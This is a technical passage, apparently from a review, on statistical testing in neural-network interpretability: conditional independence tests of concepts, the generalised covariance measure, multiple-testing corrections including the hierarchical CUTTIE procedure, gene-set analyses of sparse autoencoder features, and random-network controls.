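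He and Sutherland (2026), in *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting*, point out that this problem is worse for tests that can run indefinitely, because even a small error in the estimated distribution becomes detectable with enough data. Teneggi and Sulam reduce the problem by stopping their conditional tests on real photos at 800 samples. He and Sutherland avoid redrawing. Their payoff measures whether the output and the concept still vary together after removing what the other variables predict about each. A correction lowers the payoff to keep the game approximately fair, and the 5% guarantee is exact only if the analyst can calculate this correction exactly. In their experiments, which include fairness tasks but no concept tests of this kind, the method produced far fewer false positives than earlier betting tests with estimated distributions.

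### What the betting tests found

Teneggi and Sulam first ran the tests on artificial data, where they could redraw values from the true distributions. They trained a network that counted coloured digits in images with over 99% accuracy, and tested how its count of red threes depended on its counts of the other digits. Each image had two or three red threes, with probabilities that depended on the numbers of green fives and orange threes. The number of blue zeros affected the number of red threes only through the number of green fives. Blue zeros had the same role as snow in the dog example.

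The conditional test kept false positives for blue zeros within the 5% level. It needed a fair amount of data, since with 100 images it ranked the irrelevant blue twos ahead of green fives. It also needed a suitable kernel, the function that measures how similar two data points are. With a linear kernel, the test almost never rejected the null hypothesis.

The tests found that green fives were "important" to the count of red threes. But a network that counts red threes correctly and ignores green fives would give the same result, because the counts of the two digits are related in the images. Teneggi and Sulam compared the tests with heat maps of the pixels that influence the output. The maps highlighted only the red threes, and they warn that this could mislead users, because users would not learn about the green fives. But the maps may well have shown correctly what the network used.

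Another experiment tested eight vision-language models on real photos from the dataset Animals with Attributes 2. For each of ten animal classes, it tested ten attributes that the animal has and ten that it lacks. The ten top-ranked attributes matched the ten real ones with an average F1 score of 0.65 for the global test and 0.57 for the conditional test. A linear model that predicts the class from concept values scored 0.53. Picking ten attributes at random would give an average of 0.5, so the conditional test did only slightly better than chance by this measure. But this is a poor measure, because an attribute that the animal lacks can matter by lowering the class score.

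The local test did much better on bird photos, with an F1 score of 0.93, but this is less impressive than it looks because the seven "present" concepts for each photo were the ones most distinctive of the bird's species. Photos that share a distinctive concept are more likely to show the same species, so the model tends to give them a higher score for that species whether or not it uses the concept.

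On both the animal photos and Imagenette, the conditional test rejected less often than the global one. Teneggi and Sulam explain this by calling conditional independence the stronger condition, but neither kind of independence implies the other. A more likely explanation is that the concepts overlap, so each adds little information beyond the other 19.

### Correlating what is left over

Another approach is to predict both the output and the concept from the other concepts, and then check whether the prediction errors are correlated. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, turn this into a test that works with almost any regression method. Let $x_i$ be the amount of snow in photo $i$, $y_i$ the output and $z_i$ the other concepts. The analyst fits one regression $\hat f$ that predicts snow from the other concepts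 and another, $\hat g$, that predicts the output from them. For each photo, the analyst multiplies the two errors:

$$R_i = \bigl(x_i - \hat f(z_i)\bigr)\bigl(y_i - \hat g(z_i)\bigr)$$

The generalised covariance measure (GCM) is the average product, scaled by its standard error:

$$T = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\bar R}{\text{sd}(R)}$$

If the null hypothesis is true and the regressions are accurate enough, $T$ approximately follows a standard normal distribution. The test rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level when $|T| > 1.96$.

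In the dog example, the best predictions for thick-furred dogs are 0.75 for snow and 0.8 for the "husky" label:

| Thick-furred dogs | Snow error | Label error | Product | Photos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, "husky" | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 240 | 12 |
| Snow, other label | 0.25 | −0.8 | −0.20 | 60 | −12 |
| No snow, "husky" | −0.75 | 0.2 | −0.15 | 80 | −12 |
| No snow, other label | −0.75 | −0.8 | 0.60 | 20 | 12 |

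The totals add up to zero, as do those for short-furred dogs, so $T = 0$. If the analyst left fur out and predicted with the overall averages, $T$ would be about 14.

The regressions don't have to be perfect. Shah and Peters show that, apart from some milder conditions, the *product* of their mean squared errors only has to shrink faster than $1/n$, so one good regression can make up for a mediocre one. Suppose each regression's predictions have a mean squared error of 0.01 relative to the ideal predictions, and the products $R_i$ have a standard deviation of about 1. In the worst case, this shifts $T$ by $\sqrt{n \times 0.01 \times 0.01}$. With 10,000 photos the shift is 1, which raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 17%. With a million photos the shift is 10, and a false positive is almost certain. An analyst who runs more photos through the network must therefore improve the regressions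 too.

The GCM can also miss real dependence because it uses only the average product. If snow raises the husky score for thick-furred dogs and lowers it for short-furred ones, the effects may cancel. Kernel tests can avoid this by weighting the products differently for different kinds of photo. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the GCM is nearly a special case of one such test. It also finds that a well-chosen weighting is necessary for good power but tends to produce more false positives.

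*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) applies the GCM to the units of a network that predicts DNA activity, testing groups of units in a hierarchy. It distinguishes a unit's activations, which can show that the unit carries information about the true DNA activity, from its relevance scores, which trace the network's output back to the unit and also reflect how the rest of the network uses it.

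### Why no test works for every distribution

Shah and Peters also prove that no test of conditional independence can be both valid and useful without further assumptions. If the variables are continuous, a test that rejects true null hypotheses at most 5% of the time for every possible distribution also rejects every false null hypothesis at most 5% of the time. This holds for any sample size, so the test is no better than rejecting at random in 5% of cases.

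The proof works by storing one variable in the distant digits of another. Suppose the husky score depends on snow even when fur is known. We round each photo's fur value to six decimal places and write its snow value in the digits that follow, so a fur value of 0.417200 and a snow value of 0.83 become a new fur value of 0.41720083. The exact new fur value determines the snow value, so snow adds no further information and the null hypothesis is now true. But the data have hardly changed, so a test that often rejected the null for the original data will also often reject it for the new data, while a valid test may reject a true null at most 5% of the time. If a particular test is still affected by the change, the snow value can be written in later digits. The full proof adds a little noise to keep the variables continuous.

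Ordinary independence tests don't have this problem, because the analyst can shuffle one of the two variables. If fur has only a few possible values, as in the table of dogs, the analyst can also shuffle snow among photos with the same fur. This doesn't work when fur is continuous, because hardly any two photos have exactly the same value.

Several assumptions rescue conditional tests:

- The conditioning variables take only a few values, so the analyst can test within each group and combine the results.
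- The analyst knows the distribution of the concept given the others, as the betting test requires.
- The regressions predict the output and the concept accurately enough, as the GCM requires.
- The distributions change smoothly with the conditioning variables, so photos with similar fur values can stand in for exact matches.

He et al. argue that the hidden-digit construction doesn't explain why popular tests so often fail in practice. They trace the false positives of kernel tests mainly to errors in the regressions. For concept tests, checking how well the regressions predict is therefore more useful than worrying that information about snow is hidden in the eighth decimal place.

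Theorists have also asked whether a test could meet a weaker guarantee, a question that He and Sutherland described as open. Under this guarantee, the false-positive rate settles at 5% for each distribution as the sample grows, but the sample needed may be arbitrarily large. The title of a September 2026 paper, *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, suggests that the answer is largely negative.

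### Gene sets that vanish

Gene sets overlap even more than concepts do, because databases place small sets inside larger ones. Conditional tests of gene sets are an established method in genome-wide association studies, which look for genetic variants that are more common in people with a particular trait. A widely used tool is MAGMA, which de Leeuw, Mooij and colleagues (2015) introduced in *MAGMA*. It combines the variants in each gene into a score $Y_g$, which is high if the gene is strongly associated with the trait. It then fits a regression with genes as the data points:

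$$Y_g = \beta_0 + \beta_S S_g + \beta_C C_g + \text{technical covariates} + \varepsilon_g$$

$S_g$ is 1 if gene $g$ belongs to the set being tested and 0 otherwise, and $C_g$ is the same indicator for another set. Without the $C_g$ term, $\beta_S = 0$ is the ordinary competitive null hypothesis. With the $C_g$ term, the null hypothesis is that membership of the tested set adds nothing beyond membership of the other set. The model also allows for correlation between neighbouring genes, which people tend to inherit together.

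de Leeuw, Stringer and colleagues (2018), in *Conditional and interaction gene-set analysis reveals novel functional pathways for blood pressure*, applied this model to 360,243 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study. On its own, the gene set for heart development had a p-value of 0.0000016 for pulse pressure, the difference between the higher and lower blood pressure readings. After conditioning on the larger set for cardiovascular system development, which contains it, the p-value was 0.40.

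This means there is no clear evidence that heart development genes are more strongly associated with blood pressure than other cardiovascular genes, so the larger set is enough to describe the finding. Heart development genes may still be relevant to blood pressure.

Across three measures of blood pressure, the standard analysis found 219 significant associations with gene sets and with gene activity in particular tissues. After conditioning on general factors, such as how active each gene is overall, 53 remained significant. Conditioning those 53 on one another left 37, which probably reflected only 29 distinct signals. In simulations, the standard test rejected the null hypothesis far too often for irrelevant gene sets that overlapped with relevant ones, while the conditional test had the correct error rate.

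Some gene sets mattered only in combination with something else. The set for regulation of blood pressure showed little association on its own, which is surprising in a study of blood pressure, but genes in the set that were especially active in the heart had a strong association. The regression detected this because it included the product of the two variables. A concept test could include the product of stripes and hooves to check whether stripes count towards "zebra" only on an animal with hooves.

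### Choosing what to condition on

The result of a conditional test depends on the list of other concepts. If fur isn't on the list, snow will look important. If the list includes "sled dog", which is almost a synonym for "husky", even fur may seem to add nothing. Teneggi and Sulam avoid the worst cases on Imagenette by removing concepts that share a word with a class name, such as "gasoline" for the class "gas pump".

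A list of concepts can be too long. The concept values and the class score are all computed from the same embedding. If the embedding has 512 numbers, the values of 512 concepts with linearly independent directions determine it, and so determine the class score. No other concept can then add information about the score, even the one whose direction the classifier relies on most. Teneggi and Sulam test about 20 concepts at a time, well below this limit. A result should be stated with its list, e.g. "snow adds information about the husky score beyond fur, ears and grass".

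Even with fur on the list, a poor measurement of it can make snow look important. Suppose the fur direction misclassifies a random 10% of the dogs in the table. Among those it classifies as thick-furred, 77.5% of the snowy photos and 55% of the others get the "husky" label. The conditional test will correctly detect that snow adds information about the label beyond measured fur, but the analyst will wrongly conclude that it adds information beyond the dog's actual fur.

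### Concepts that hide each other

If the list contains both "snow" and "ice", each may seem to add nothing to the other, even if the two together matter a lot. If their values have a correlation of 0.95, for example, ice predicts about 90% of the variance in snow, which leaves only about 10% for the test to use. The analyst then needs roughly ten times as many photos to detect the same effect than if the two were uncorrelated.

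An analyst can test the two concepts as a group, with the null hypothesis that snow and ice together add nothing to the rest of the list. If the test rejects this hypothesis but neither concept is significant alone, the analyst can reasonably conclude that at least one of them matters but can't tell from the data which one. De Leeuw and colleagues similarly kept overlapping gene sets together when they couldn't separate their associations. In the extreme case, the sets "cardiovascular system development" and "circulatory system development" contained the same 764 genes, so no statistical test could distinguish them.

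### Independence and use

The result of a conditional test depends on the photos as well as the network, so a concept can pass or fail for reasons unrelated to what the network computes. In the green fives example, the output could depend statistically on a concept without the network using it. A network can also use a concept that its output is conditionally independent of. Suppose a classifier's husky score is 2 × fur + 1 × snow, but in the available photos, every thick-furred dog is in snow and no other dog is. Once fur is known, snow never varies, so the null hypothesis of conditional independence is true and no valid test should reject it. Yet the classifier uses snow, and adding snow to a photo of a beagle would raise its husky score by 1.

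Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on images in which red and triangles always occurred together. Testing it on similar images would pose the same problem, but testing it on images that include red squares would not. The test result therefore depends on which images the analyst samples.

Whether this is a weakness depends on the claim. A conditional test can show which concepts help to predict the classifier's output on ordinary dog photos. But finding out how the classifier will classify a beagle in snow requires an intervention that changes the snow and leaves the fur alone.

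## Testing many concepts, units and layers at once

A study of 20 concepts, 10 layers and 10 classes involves 2,000 tests. If every null hypothesis is true and every test is valid, about 100 of those tests will reject the null at a cut-off of 0.05. Testing a network's individual units can involve even more tests, since a layer can have hundreds of units and researchers may compare each with hundreds of concepts.

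### Two kinds of correction

For 2,000 tests, the Bonferroni correction lowers a cut-off of 0.05 to 0.05/2,000 = 0.000025. Each true null hypothesis then has at most a 0.000025 chance of being rejected, so the probability of at least one false rejection among all the tests, called the family-wise error rate, is at most 2,000 × 0.000025 = 0.05. This holds however the tests are related, though the correction is stricter than it needs to be if neighbouring layers give nearly the same results.

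Kim and colleagues correct for only two hypotheses, which would still leave about 50 false rejections among the 2,000 tests. With the same correction, even testing 20 concepts at 10 layers for a single class would produce about five.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, from 1995, controls the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false rejections among all rejections. The analyst sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$-th one with $0.05\,k/m$. The procedure rejects the null hypothesis for the last p-value that is within its cut-off and for every smaller one. Here are the five smallest p-values from ten tests, where the other five are all above 0.2:

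| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.025 |

Without a correction, all five results would be significant. Two remain significant under Bonferroni and four under Benjamini-Hochberg. The third result's p-value is above its own cut-off, but Benjamini-Hochberg still counts it as significant because the fourth is within its cut-off.

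If the procedure rejects 200 null hypotheses, about 10 of the rejections may be false. The guarantee holds when the tests are independent or positively correlated in certain ways. It applies to the whole list, so a researcher who picks out the ten most surprising results could easily pick mostly false ones. The false discovery rate suits a search for concepts to follow up, but the family-wise error rate is the better standard for a single serious claim, such as that a medical model relies on skin colour.

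Neither correction can fix p-values that are wrong to begin with. In the last-layer example with 500 runs, the t-test rejected the null hypothesis for 91% of meaningless concepts. Lowering the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.000025 only reduces this to about 81%.

Ranking a concept among random sets gives valid p-values, but the number of sets limits how small they can be. With 1,000 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, so a Bonferroni correction for 2,000 tests would require at least 39,999 sets. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure could work with 1,000, but only if at least 40 of the tests reached the smallest possible value. With 40 matched control concepts, the minimum is 0.024, so a Bonferroni correction can cover at most two tests.

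### A tree of units

Testing units one at a time causes another problem when they are correlated. If two units respond to nearly the same thing, each adds little to the other, just as snow and ice hid each other in the conditional test. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (October 2026) introduces a procedure called CUTTIE, which tests groups of units first and works down to smaller ones:

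1. Keep the trained network fixed and collect two new samples of inputs, one for building a tree and one for testing.
2. On the first sample, measure how strongly the units in a layer are correlated. Merge the most similar units into clusters, then merge those clusters, until one cluster contains the whole layer. Small clusters then contain only units that are all strongly correlated with one another.
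3. On the second sample, test the whole layer. The null hypothesis for a cluster is that its units carry no information about the measured outcome beyond what the layer's other units carry. The test is a version of the generalised covariance measure that uses the largest result over all the units and classes involved.
4. If the test rejects, test the two clusters that make up this one, and continue downwards. Stop wherever a test fails to reject.

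For a cluster $C$ with $|C|$ units in a layer of $M$ units, the adjusted p-value is

$$p_C^{\text{adj}} = \min\left(1,\; p_C\,\frac{M}{|C|}\right)$$

The test rejects if this is at most 0.05. The whole layer therefore faces the ordinary cut-off, while a single unit faces the full Bonferroni cut-off of $0.05/M$. Here is an example with eight units:

| Cluster | p-value | Multiplier | Adjusted p-value | Result |
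|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 8 units | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | Reject |
| Units 1–4 | 0.010 | 2 | 0.020 | Reject |
| Units 5–8 | 0.030 | 2 | 0.060 | Stop |
| Units 1–2 | 0.010 | 4 | 0.040 | Reject |
| Units 3–4 | 0.200 | 4 | 0.800 | Stop |
| Unit 1 | 0.020 | 8 | 0.160 | Stop |
| Unit 2 | 0.040 | 8 | 0.320 | Stop |

The analyst can conclude that units 1 and 2 together carry information that the rest of the layer lacks, but can't tell which of the two carries it.

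The procedure keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 0.05. It reaches a cluster only after rejecting every cluster above it, so any false rejection requires rejecting at least one of the largest clusters with a true null hypothesis, meaning those that don't lie inside another such cluster. Each of these has at most a $0.05\,|C|/M$ chance of rejection. They can't overlap, because any two clusters in a tree are either separate or nested, so their sizes add up to at most $M$ and their chances of rejection add up to at most 0.05.

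This argument requires valid p-values, which require accurate regressions. It also requires a tree that doesn't depend on the test data. If an analyst grouped units by how closely they tracked the outcome in the test data, some clusters would consist of units that tracked it by chance, and their p-values would be too small.

The tree helps find groups of units that the data can't separate. It doesn't make a single unit easier to detect, because the unit must still meet the Bonferroni cut-off and is tested only if every cluster above it passes.

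### Planted motifs

The paper first tries CUTTIE on simulated data with a known answer. Each input is a random DNA sequence of 512 letters, and each of 32 motifs (random eight-letter words) has a 30% chance of appearing in it. Sixteen of the motifs raise one of four outcomes, to which the simulation adds noise. The network is written by hand, with one unit per motif, and uses only some of its units:

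| | Motif affects the outcome | Motif has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Network uses the unit | 8 units | 8 units ("shortcuts") |
| Network ignores the unit | 8 units | 8 units |

When CUTTIE tests the units' activations, it should find the 16 units in the middle column. When it tests relevance scores, which also reflect how the network uses each unit, it should find only the 8 in the top left.

In 200 repeats of each scenario, the family-wise error rate stayed close to 5%. With at least 2,000 sequences, CUTTIE found nearly all the right units in the basic scenario. The other scenarios were harder:

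- **Imperfect units.** Each unit sometimes missed its motif or responded to a similar word that had no effect. This lowered the power but didn't raise the error rate.
- **Correlated shortcuts.** Motifs with no effect tended to appear alongside motifs that had one. Testing each unit on its own, with a Bonferroni correction but without conditioning on the others, produced a false rejection in nearly every repeat.
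- **Redundant units.** Four pairs of motifs had a correlation of 0.9. CUTTIE narrowed the information down to almost every pair even with 200 sequences, while conditional tests of single units needed 2,000.

In the correlated-shortcut scenario, CUTTIE's tests on relevance scores also selected four shortcuts once there were 2,000 sequences. These were correct rejections of the null hypothesis as stated. The four motifs tended to appear with real motifs that the network ignored, so their units carried information that no other unit in the test had. A unit can therefore be selected even if its own motif has no effect on the outcome.

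One of the baselines was weak. It picked the units with the highest average scores, which don't depend on the outcome, so it did no better than choosing at random. The simulation also favored the regressions, because the outcomes were simple sums of the motifs. The error rate may not stay correct in trained networks, where units depend on one another in more complicated ways.

### Zebrafish embryos

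The paper then applies CUTTIE to a trained network with 352 units in five layers. The network takes 512 letters of zebrafish DNA as input and predicts how accessible that stretch is in each of 12 embryonic cell types. Accessibility is a sign of whether the cell is using the DNA. The network's predictions had an average correlation of 0.62 with measured accessibility.

The tests used relevance scores on 18,000 stretches of DNA, the 1,500 most specific to each cell type. With each layer tested at a level of 0.005, the family-wise error rate over the whole network should be at most 2.5%. CUTTIE selected 112 of the 352 units. A second tree, which groups similar cell types, indicated which types a unit helps tell apart. Units in the first layer were mostly specific to one cell type, while many in the next three layers were shared by related types.

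These error rates rest on assumptions that the data may not fully meet. The 18,000 stretches come from two chromosomes held out of training, but the researchers had used the same chromosomes to choose the best version of the network, so the test data were not entirely independent of it. This effect is probably small. Stretches from the same part of a chromosome may also not be independent of one another.

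To find out what the selected units detect, the researchers compared each unit's pattern with 1,019 known motifs and reported the best match. Several matches make biological sense. For example, a unit specific to the endoderm (the layer of the embryo that forms the gut) matched the motif for GATA2, a protein that regulates other genes. But any unit will have a best match among 1,019 motifs, and the error control covers only the selection of units. Running the same comparison on the 240 unselected units would show whether the selected ones match known biology any better.

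The tree formula also applies to concepts. An analyst with 20 concepts could arrange them in advance into groups of five, such as textures, colours, body parts and backgrounds, then test all 20 together at 0.05, each group at 0.0125 and each single concept at 0.0025. This requires a valid test for a whole group, such as a test of whether the textures together add information about the class score beyond the other concepts.

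### Gene set tests on a network's features

Some researchers already apply gene set tests to neural networks. Single-cell models are trained on gene expression in millions of individual cells. A sparse autoencoder can break a model's activations into thousands of features. To label a feature, researchers list the genes most closely associated with it and look for gene sets that overlap with the list.

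In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested 82,525 features of the model Geneformer and 24,527 features of another model, scGPT. For each feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes with the highest average activation and tested them against five databases with Fisher's exact test, which is the same as the overlap test. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction at 5%, 52.4% of Geneformer's features and 31.0% of scGPT's had at least one significant term.

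The number of tests is unlikely to explain these percentages. If the 20 genes were drawn at random from a suitable background list, only about 5% of features would get a term, even if the correction was applied to each feature separately. The choice of background list and the correlation between genes are more serious concerns.

The paper doesn't say which background list it used. Geneformer's features came from 2,000 cells of a single leukaemia cell line, so a background of all human genes would make gene sets active in those cells look enriched.

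Fisher's test also ignores the correlation between genes. One Geneformer feature has several cell-division genes at the top of its list. Its match with "cell cycle" is real but may only mean that the feature follows a group of genes that are active at the same time.

Kendiukhov's follow-up supports this reading. It used cells in which researchers had suppressed one of 48 transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on or off. Only 3 of the 48 suppressions led to changes in features that matched the protein's known target genes. Kendiukhov concludes that the models have learned which genes are active together, but very little about which genes control which.

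A control with random features would help to interpret the 52.4%, but the paper doesn't report one. An analyst could draw random directions in Geneformer's activation space, list the top 20 genes for each and run the same tests. If 45% of random directions also got a term, the features would hardly stand out, but if only 6% did, the 52.4% would be impressive, and the background or the correlation between genes would be much less likely to explain it.

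### An earlier study with a looser cut-off

*Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* found Gene Ontology terms for 4,374 features of the single-cell model multiDGD, 82% of the active ones. For each feature, the study compared the cells where it was most active with cells where it was inactive, and looked for gene sets whose predicted expression differed.

The background was suitable, since it consisted of the 13,431 genes in the data. But the study recorded every term with a p-value below 0.01. It found 2,499 different terms, so it must have tested each feature against at least that many. About 25 of them would pass by chance for each feature, compared with the observed average of 95.5. If the tests were independent and exact, almost every random list of genes would get at least one term. The 82% is therefore not strong evidence that the features are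 meaningful, although exact numbers are hard to give because tests based on small counts tend to be conservative.

The genes are also very strongly correlated. multiDGD computes its predictions from an embedding of only 20 numbers per cell, so the 13,431 predicted expression levels can't vary independently. Both tests in the study nevertheless treat the genes as independent. The features overlap too, because the sparse autoencoder had 10,000 units for 20 input numbers, a size chosen with the expectation that some would be redundant. Some broad terms appeared more than 2,500 times, so they do little to distinguish one feature from another.

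Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, object that such gene lists can include genes merely correlated with a feature. They start from a cell that activates the feature and find the most similar cells that don't. They then replace one gene's expression level at a time with the level from those cells and measure how much the feature's activation falls. They rank the genes by this effect, largest first, for GSEA.

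This is a better way to find out which genes a feature responds to, but the statistical problem remains. When GSEA is given only a ranked list, it has no people or cells to shuffle, so it shuffles genes, which again ignores their correlation. The gene sets can also be tiny. On average, a biological process in the Gene Ontology contains only 3.6 of the 1,200 genes in each scGPT input.

Claye and colleagues had an immunologist rate 20 features and 20 single units from each model without knowing which were which. The immunologist found the features easier to interpret. This supports using features instead of units, but the study would still need to include random directions to show how much evidence a plausible label provides.

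### Matching single units to concepts

Other tests measure whether a single unit responds to a concept. According to the CUTTIE paper, Bykov and colleagues (2023) test whether a unit's activations differ between inputs with and without the concept, and evaluate each p-value at 0.05 without correcting for the number of tests. If an analyst tests a unit against 1,000 concepts and picks the best fit, the smallest p-value will typically be around 0.0007 even when the unit is unrelated to all of them.

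*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) corrects for testing every pair of unit and concept. It examines the 2,304 units of TabPFN, a model for tabular data, on four prediction tasks from a hospital emergency department, with diagnosis codes as the concepts. For each code, it ranks the units by how much information they carry about that code. A unit's surprisal for a code is $-\log(\text{share of units that do at least as well})$. Its selectivity $s$ for the code is that surprisal divided by the sum of its surprisals for all the codes.

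With $N$ units and $C$ concepts, their corrected p-value is

$$p = \min\bigl(1,\; 2NC \cdot \min\bigl(p_{\text{rank}},\; (1-s)^{C-1}\bigr)\bigr)$$

where $p_{\text{rank}}$ is the share of units that do at least as well. This share can't be smaller than $1/N$, and multiplying $1/N$ by $2NC$ gives $2C$, which is more than 1. The ranking can therefore never be significant after the correction, however well a unit does. As Knauer and Rodner acknowledge, everything depends on the selectivity.

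They tested one unit-concept pair per task, the one with the best combination of surprisal and selectivity. Two of the four pairs were significant. One paired a unit with congenital malformations when the model predicted transfers to intensive care (selectivity 0.73, p = 0.000002), and the other paired a unit with transport accidents when it predicted hospital admission (selectivity 0.62, p = 0.006). Both would remain significant after a further correction for the four tasks.

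However, the formula assumes that a unit's surprisals for different codes are independent, which Knauer and Rodner list as a limitation. The p-value is very sensitive to this assumption because the number of concepts is in the exponent. A selectivity of 0.73 gives a p-value of about 0.000001 with 20 independent concepts but 0.35 with 10, so the result would no longer be significant if the diagnosis codes overlapped enough to behave like half as many.

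### Rules that fail on new data

Describing a feature after looking at its examples is also a kind of multiple testing, because the person or model writing the description chooses from countless possible ones. No correction can adjust for all of them, but an analyst can test the chosen description on new examples.

Zhang and colleagues tested rules for features from 36 sparse autoencoders trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B. They used a language model to try to write a rule for the tokens (words or pieces of words) that activate each feature. It produced a rule for 79% of randomly chosen features, but about two-thirds of these rules failed a test on held-out tokens, leaving only 26% of the features with a rule that passed. Passing required a balanced accuracy of at least 0.75, where guessing gives 0.5.

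Even a held-out test can be too easy. A rule for one feature related to the letter "b" scored 0.93 on a held-out sample but only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues explain that the sample contained equal numbers of tokens from each group, so a rule that was too broad could still score well. Most tokens in the full vocabulary don't activate the feature, and a broad rule wrongly accepts many of them.

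### Layers and concepts that go unreported

A correction only works if it accounts for every test the analyst ran. Suppose someone tests the concept "stripes" at ten layers and reports only the layer with the smallest p-value. If the tests were independent, the chance of a false rejection would be $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%, instead of 5%. Trying three pools of random images at each layer would raise it to 79%. Results from neighbouring layers are usually correlated, so the true figures would be lower. A reader who sees only one layer and one pool can't tell that the analyst tried others.

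Choosing which concepts to report raises the same problem. An analyst who tests stripes, dots, manes, hooves and grass but writes only about stripes has still run five tests. Dropping concepts because their CAVs were inaccurate is less harmful if the analyst sets the accuracy threshold before seeing the scores.

New photos for concept tests are usually easy to get, so the analyst can collect enough to split into two halves. The analyst can try any number of layers and random pools on one half, choose one combination, and test only that combination on the other half. The second test needs no correction for the search.

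If no unused data remain, the analyst can at least disclose the search. Zhang and colleagues say they set their thresholds by hand and only partly checked whether other values would change the results. They also list the analyses they added after seeing the first results. One of these, the count of tokens with a given letter in second place, is their main evidence that features for a letter respond to it anywhere near the start of a word.

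## Untrained networks and interventions as controls

Controls such as random photos and shuffled labels change the concept, but an analyst can instead keep the concept and replace the network's trained weights with random numbers. An untrained network has learned nothing about zebras or film reviews, so if a method finds a concept there as clearly as in the trained network, the finding isn't evidence that the trained network learned the concept.

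### A dead salmon and a random BERT

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photos of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Some regions of its brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the photos, because the analysis tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the language model BERT random weights, runs 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and averages each sentence's activations over its tokens. It then finds each layer's principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Several components correlate with whether the review is positive (p < 0.05), and a simple probe predicts the sentiment better than chance.

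The correlations probably wouldn't remain significant after correction for multiple testing. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because sentiment can be readable in an untrained network. Random weights turn "awful" and "wonderful" into different numbers, and the average over a sentence retains some information about which words it contained. The probe's success is therefore not evidence that the network learned about sentiment.

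The paper's remedy is to run the whole analysis on many random networks too, and rank the trained network's result, such as the probe's accuracy, among theirs. The p-value has the same formula as for random sets of photos, but the sampling unit is now the network. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. Reaching significance at the 0.05 level after a Bonferroni correction over BERT's 12 layers would require at least 239 random networks.

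The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each:

- **Sentiment in BERT.** On 1,000 sentences, probes on every trained layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than probes on random networks.
- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Only the middle layers were significantly better than random networks.
- **Locations of places in Pythia-160M.** The random networks kept the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens at the input. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers improved it slightly, and the final layers were significantly better than random ones.

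The sentiment result shows that doing better than chance is a very weak test of what a model has learned. It doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment from training, since BERT's advantage over random networks grew in the later layers, and averaging over a sentence is a crude way to represent it.

### Which network to compare with

An analyst can randomise different parts of the network, and each choice addresses a different question.

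| Comparison | What a better score in the trained network supports |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Training added something beyond the architecture and the input |
| All weights random except the embeddings | The later layers added something beyond the trained embeddings |
| One block of layers random | That block contributes |
| A partly trained copy | The rest of the training contributed |
| A random rotation of a layer's activations | The result depends on particular units |

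Rotating a model's activations is a suitable control for claims about single units, such as "unit 40 detects stripes". It can't test a linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights in the same way gives the same predictions.

*PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks that solve physics equations, and compares each one with 5 untrained networks and, in its main set, 15 networks trained on other equations. To pass, a concept has to score above the 95th percentile of these control networks. The paper does not use shuffling as a control because its concepts vary smoothly in space and time, and shuffling destroys that smoothness, so every concept passed easily. Similarly, random photos are a weak control for stripes because they lack the coherence of a real concept set.

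A comparison with untrained networks is self-contained, in the terms used for gene sets, because it compares a concept's scores with and without training and doesn't consider other concepts. Untrained networks do much better than guessing, but a trained network may still beat them on almost any concept related to its task. Passing the test would then not distinguish the concept from other task-related concepts, just as the laughter signature's success in breast cancer did not distinguish it from random gene signatures.

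### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to address a related problem with probes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that a probe can score well by memorising the label for each word. In a control task, each word gets a random label and keeps it throughout, so "dog" might always be 3 and "run" always 1. A probe can only learn these labels by memorising them word by word.

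A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose a large probe identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy and learns the random labels with 92% accuracy, while a small one scores 95% and 65%. The small probe's result is better evidence that the activations represent parts of speech, because its selectivity is 30 points instead of 5. The random labels act as a random concept, so the comparison tests the competitive null hypothesis that the real concept is no easier to read than an arbitrary one.

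### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Control tasks test the probe, but researchers also need to know whether the features a sparse autoencoder finds come from training. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports on autoencoders trained on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For some copies, the researchers redrew every weight at random but kept the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. Other copies kept the trained embeddings or used the weights from before training.

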